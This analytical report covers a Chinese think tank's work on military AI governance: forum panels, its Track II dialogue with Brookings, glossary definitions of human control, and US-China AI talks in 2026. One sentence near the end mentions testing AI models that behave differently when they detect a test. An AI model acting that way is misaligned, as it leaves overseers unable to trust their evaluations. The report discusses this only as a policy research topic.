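Zhang Bo, the keynote speaker, separated dangers that arise because AI is immature from those that arise because it is a "double-edged sword". Misidentified targets are mostly the first kind, and better engineering should reduce them. Arms races are the second kind and may get worse as AI improves. Gregory Allen compared AI to electricity, which caused many fires and accidents until people put great effort into making it safe. His analogy fits the first kind of danger, but safer engineering would not remove the threat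 from a rival who wants an effective weapon.

Sun Maosong's view was closer to Stefanick's cautious one. He said that AI could win only at single tasks under set conditions, like the Go program AlphaGo, and could not learn the surprise tactics of *The Art of War*. He warned against making policy too far ahead of the technology. AI has since become far more general, so that argument for waiting is much weaker. Rand Waltzman of RAND said the biggest problem was stopping hackers, which people seldom discussed.

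In 2020 the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed prohibiting machines from deciding to kill people, avoiding an AI arms race, and making sure people know whether they are talking to a human or a machine. He went further than anyone in the 2019 summary. His first proposal, which CISS listed without his reasons, is close to the ban that Gordon and Angelet wanted five years later. The ethicist Wendell Wallach warned that accidents could happen as people hand more tasks to complex systems, though CISS did not connect this to weapons.

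### Drones and strategic stability in 2026

The 2026 panel on unmanned systems discussed weapons that armies were already using widely. Geiss said that more autonomy and easier access were helping both states and non-state groups use drones, while defenses against them remained comparatively expensive. An attacker can therefore send many cheap drones and force the defender to spend more on stopping them.

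Fang warned about escalation, cyber and electronic attacks, and nuclear miscalculation. The ICRC did not report how he thought a drone could lead to a nuclear mistake, but one possibility is that an enemy jams a drone, it strays towards a nuclear base, and the defenders mistake it for the start of an attack. Fang asked for stronger technical safeguards, which would help with a fault like that but not if a government deliberately sent drones to find its rival's missiles.

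Georgia Hinds, the ICRC's lawyer, cautioned against assuming that autonomous weapons will be more precise than human soldiers. Supporters of these weapons often make that claim, though no speaker did in the published accounts of the sessions. Hinds pointed out that drones with heavy explosives still cause severe civilian harm in populated areas. Even a drone that hits the right building can kill the people next door. Qi wanted regulators to distinguish between types of AI weapon, which seems sensible given that the panel's subject ranged from remotely piloted aircraft to swarms.

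Xiao hosted the CISS podcast *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) on the sidelines of the same forum. Her guests were Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, and Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR. The question in the episode's introduction is whether AI will strengthen strategic stability or increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation. According to the introduction, decision cycles are getting shorter, a point Xiao had also made in 2025, and military operations are becoming much more transparent.

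Greater transparency could reduce panic by letting both sides see that no attack is coming. It could also increase the pressure to fire early if AI makes it possible to find hidden missile launchers or submarines.

The center's published notes give the topics and their times but not the guests' answers. About 13 minutes cover how AI changes strategic stability and what new instabilities it creates. The next half hour or so is mostly about diplomacy and institutions, including UN consultations in Geneva, UNIDIR's new center on AI, and talks between the Chinese and American governments. The last two topics are how to build trust across cultural differences and what to expect over the next five years.

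## How the forum work connects to the center's other AI security work

The center's first session at the World Peace Forum in 2019 led to its main AI project, a Track II dialogue with the Brookings Institution. Several of the same people have since spoken at UN meetings, written the center's reports and returned to the forum. Some of their proposals resemble what the Chinese and American governments agreed to in 2026, but there is little evidence that the governments took them from the center.

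### The dialogue with Brookings

At a webinar in January 2025, Xiao Qian said the dialogue began when Brookings approached Fu Ying after the center's July 2019 forum session and asked for talks on AI and national security. The transcript, Brookings Institution's *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), also includes two accounts of earlier origins. Chris Meserole, who helped launch the dialogue at Brookings, dated it to "2018 or so", when breakthroughs like AlphaGo had started talk of an arms race. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the talks, recalled his own conversation with a senior figure. These accounts are compatible if Brookings already had the idea and found its Chinese partner at the forum.

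The teams held their first round in Beijing on October 23, 2019, and had met 14 times by June 2026, usually in third countries or by video. The Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the Berggruen Institute as another funder. Meserole wanted to begin with two countries because he thought norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had started between the superpowers and then reached everyone else.

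Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most valuable ones described how AI systems fail. If a country believes that its rival doesn't understand the dangers and will rush ahead, it has an excuse to cut corners on safety too. A memo in which the rival's experts describe those dangers weakens that excuse but doesn't remove it, because the rival's army can ignore dangers that its experts understand.

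The teams also worked through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which side was China and which was the United States. Participants could then discuss how to contain an accident without defending their own government. Some of the first scenarios combined AI with nuclear weapons. Later, the organizers put Chinese and American players on the same team and gave them a conventional war that an AI error threatened to escalate. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that nearly everyone kept insisting on human control because nobody knew how the AI would behave.

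The dialogue has closer links to defense institutions than most of the forum's AI sessions. Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. Zhu Qichao of China's National University of Defense Technology led the Chinese project in 2021, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V*. An American AI company has also taken part in the dialogue, but none appears on the forum's surviving speaker lists. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic moderated a session on military uses of AI in Milan in September 2023, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 8th Round of US-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

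Xiao is the clearest link between the dialogue and the forum. She has been in the dialogue since the start and spoke on the forum's 2025 panel. Lu was a guest on the podcast she hosted alongside the 2026 forum. Tom Stefanick, who worked at Brookings, spoke at the forum in 2019, but the center's accounts of the dialogue's fifth and eighth rounds don't list him as a participant.

Fu Ying opened the fifth round of the talks by video in October 2021. She hoped the talks would help people understand the risks of military AI, so that competition between China and the United States would not escalate into a dangerous conflict. Her argument at the forum two years earlier had been more general.

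The center holds a separate China–Europe dialogue on AI safety and governance with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss organization that mediates conflicts. The two organizations met in Munich in February 2026 and again in Geneva on June 17 to prepare the next session. Much less is public about these talks than about those with Brookings.

### What the two sides mean by "control"

Early in the Brookings dialogue, the participants noticed they were using the same words for different things. Xiao said the five official nuclear powers had encouraged them by publishing a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of work. The AI project took an easier route, with each team publishing its own definitions. Forrest called the result a "common glossary", which is misleading because neither team had to accept the other's definitions.

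The American team published its list of terms in August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The Chinese team also released its first list in 2024. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

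"Meaningful human control" is a good example of the differences. In Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), it has three parts:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to make sure that the action is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon, and its operators have had proper training.

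The Chinese experts noted in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) that the phrase is not an official military term. They understood it to mean that a person confirms the weapon's work at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes.

For the missile that circles and dives on radars, a commander who knows the weapon and the area well could meet all three American conditions at launch. The Chinese definition would still require someone to confirm the target before the dive, so it is stricter here. Neither team's definition binds its government.

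The American definition comes from a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. Scharre spoke at the center's 2019 forum session, but the paper predates the session, so his visit to Beijing probably had nothing to do with its use in the glossary.

The Chinese category of autonomous weapons is much narrower. The American team used the Pentagon's definition, the usual one, which includes weapons that an operator can override. The Chinese team quoted a working paper that China submitted to UN talks in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones that states should prohibit and "acceptable" ones that they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, runs its whole mission without human control, cannot be stopped, kills regardless of the target or situation, and learns in ways people cannot predict.

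The wording suggests that a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable. If so, very few weapons would qualify, since an off switch would be enough to exclude one. Acceptable weapons must allow human intervention at any time, so a missile that nobody can recall but that doesn't learn seems to fit neither category.

This matters for the ban that two guests proposed at the 2025 forum, because China could endorse a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" as it defines them and still keep nearly everything that an American would call autonomous. Xiao's preference for governance over a ban also fits the official position, since the working paper warns that general prohibitions could harm countries' legitimate defense.

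Dong Ting, a fellow at the center who worked on the glossary, told the 2025 webinar that the work was about both reaching agreement and "understanding why we define things differently", according to China Daily.

### From Geneva to the forum in 2026

Xiao took this work on definitions to the United Nations' informal consultations on military AI, where governments, researchers and companies met in Geneva from June 15 to 17, 2026. According to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Participates in International AI Conferences and Academic Exchanges in Geneva* (2026), she spoke in the session on "Foundational Terms and Concepts" and explained how China understands the main terms, based on its policy documents and official positions. The center's account doesn't list the definitions, but they probably overlapped with the glossary, which relies on similar documents.

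Xiao was mainly presenting her government's views, one of the two jobs Fu gave the center. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, briefed the delegation on Chinese positions during the visit. The delegation also met Swiss and Dutch officials and visited the ICRC, which ran its panel at the forum about two weeks later. On June 18 and 19, the delegation attended a UNIDIR conference, where Xiao gave a keynote about the Brookings dialogue.

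UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, then came to Beijing and lectured to nearly 100 people at Tsinghua on June 30, with Xiao as moderator, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Dr. Robin Geiss Delivers Lecture at Tsinghua Global Vision Lecture* (2026). He saw broad agreement that humanitarian law applies to AI weapons, that people must control the use of force, and that AI should stay out of nuclear command and control. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Geiss suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and hoped that China and the United States would take it up. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel who works at the center, replied that the two countries should lead on rules and not wait for Europe.

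A moratorium would avoid the argument over what counts as an autonomous weapon, but the two governments would still have to agree on the thresholds and find a way to check that neither had crossed them. Checking is hard because an army can copy or change software without any visible sign.

The next day the center held a seminar on military AI. Geiss told the Chinese participants about the results of the Geneva consultations, so the center helped carry information in both directions. According to CISS, the attendees included experts from the Academy of Military Sciences and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. The participants debated whether states' legal reviews of new weapons also apply to autonomous ones, and how Track II talks can support official ones. Lu, Li Qiang and Zhang Ling introduced parts of the discussion. Li and Zhang had both been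 in the Geneva delegation.

UNIDIR also signed a partnership agreement with Tsinghua that week to formalize its work with the center. The two were already close. Xiao sits on UNIDIR's Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, and UNIDIR has hosted Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at the center, as a fellow. UNIDIR announced no budget or list of projects, so it is hard to know how much the agreement changes.

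Geiss and his colleague Yasmin Afina later joined the forum's AI panels, and Afina also appeared on the center's podcast. The center may have helped bring them to the forum. But UNIDIR had other contacts there, including the ICRC and CPIFA, which hosted a welcome dinner for the visitors.

### The 2026 reports and article

The center's writing in 2026 covered much more than AI weapons. In January it gathered nearly 30 Chinese experts to discuss military AI, misuse by non-state groups, and international rules, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts Forum on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2026). Misuse was also a main subject of the February talks in Munich with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, and the subject of the center's March report.

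*非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors and Its Impact on International Security") (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collects six essays. Xiao was most concerned about cyberattacks, disinformation, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous systems. She argued that advanced models mainly reduce the expertise an attacker needs, but conceded that much of the evidence still concerned possible dangers rather than actual attacks. She proposed deciding model by model what to release. Developers might publish the weights of a model with ordinary reasoning skills, which lets anyone download and change it, but restrict a model that tests had shown could help with biological weapons.

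Sun Chenghao, another researcher at the center, wrote about terrorists' use of AI. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated a video in which an AI-generated newsreader announced the group's claim of responsibility. Sun wanted international export controls to cover highly capable models. He thought American controls served mainly to win a technological competition, but he saw some use in them because they also kept advanced models from unidentified users. This view was unusual for the center, whose other 2026 publications criticize American restrictions.

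Zheng explained why the rules against nuclear proliferation would be hard to copy for AI. Governments can guard uranium, but AI models and computing power are already on the civilian market. He wanted controls on the most dangerous uses and a new round of official talks between China and the United States. His essay and one by Qi Haotian of Peking University had first appeared on the Brookings website.

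In June, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) turned to relations between China and the United States in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, which the center also published in English as *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The report's most practical essays were about gaining time in a crisis. Qi proposed a hotline deliberately limited to establishing whether an AI-related anomaly was real, faked, contained or still spreading. Each side would report when the incident happened, what was affected, how confident it was about the cause and what it had done to contain the incident, leaving blame for later.

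Dong applied a similar idea to fake videos. She noted that American officials took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters during the Cuban missile crisis, and that the two superpowers set up their hotline the next year. A forged video can now cause outrage within hours, but a forensic examination may take days or weeks. She wanted governments to contact each other before reacting, and AI companies in both countries to use labels that the other country's tools could read.

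Sun's essay in the June report is hard to reconcile with the consensus that Geiss described at Tsinghua a few weeks later. Sun wanted to extend the principle of human control over nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, and perhaps to powerful conventional weapons. But he considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, and thought AI might have some benefits there. A government could leave the launch decision to people but use AI to sort the warning data they rely on. It would then be following the principle of human control while still risking the kind of false alarm that Xiao warned about at the forum.

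Xiao made the center's case to an American audience in *Foreign Policy* on August 31. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, the center's Chinese translation and reprint of the article, proposed three areas for the coming government talks:

- **Misuse by non-state groups**, where she saw the best chance of early results. The two governments could draw up voluntary lists of AI-enabled cyber activities that they consider unacceptable.
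- **Failures of advanced systems**, which a joint technical group could study by comparing test methods and incident reports.
- **Effects on society**, such as harm to children and lost jobs. She thought this was probably the least sensitive area politically.

She also wanted each government to name emergency contacts for AI incidents. She criticized American sanctions and export controls, but also wrote that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda, which left Washington to shape much of the discussion. She hardly discussed autonomous weapons, the main subject of the forum's 2025 panel, in the article.

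### Has the work influenced governments?

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI. The previous official talks, held in Geneva in May 2024 under the Biden administration, had not continued. The new talks began within the two countries' trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry announced on September 24 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

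During Xi's visit to the United States that week, the governments agreed to hold another round of talks in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

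The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. It is unclear whether the AI round planned for November took place.

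The incident channel closely resembles what Qi proposed in June and Xiao in August. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because hotlines are an old idea and officials could easily have thought of one themselves. Xinhua's announcement credits neither the center nor any Track II dialogue. The choice of trade negotiators also suggests that the governments did not simply build on the center's network of defense and disarmament experts.

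The strongest claim of influence concerns the November 2024 agreement in which Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Forrest said at the 2025 webinar that this progress "came from the publication of a common glossary", which had appeared less than three months before the agreement. Kahl was more careful, saying that participants in the dialogue had agreed on the same principle and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. The United States had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so American officials can't have got the idea from the glossary. The dialogue may have helped to persuade Chinese officials, but neither Forrest nor Kahl offered evidence of that.

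Qi also wrote in the June report that Track II talks had had a real influence on policy, but he gave no example. Both Qi, as a participant, and Forrest, as a funder, have a stake in the claim. Qi added that the next task was to apply the results to actual military decisions, which suggests that this seldom happens now.

The center does commissioned research for the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance, according to its June report, and this gives it a way to reach Chinese officials. Advice given that way could matter more than anything the center publishes, but outsiders would probably never see it.

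Some American experts doubt how far even official talks can go. At a Brookings event in October 2026, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was the wrong model for AI at this stage because the two countries see the risks too differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He considered standards and guidelines more realistic, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for something "short of cooperation", such as exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. Kyle Chan of Brookings said that talks need an official track because Beijing has to approve them. If he is right, a Track II dialogue can prepare proposals but cannot replace official talks.

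The participants had answered much of this at the 2025 webinar. Dong defended the glossary by saying it shows where the two sides' views of risk diverge, which is the problem Lewis raised. Xiao accepted that governments might not be ready to discuss military AI directly, and said researchers should do the groundwork in the meantime. In *Foreign Policy* she described an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments make the decisions.

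Xiao believed the Brookings dialogue had met its original goal of building understanding and trust among the experts. She also said that tension between the two countries had limited its progress and that each new set of sanctions made the meetings harder.
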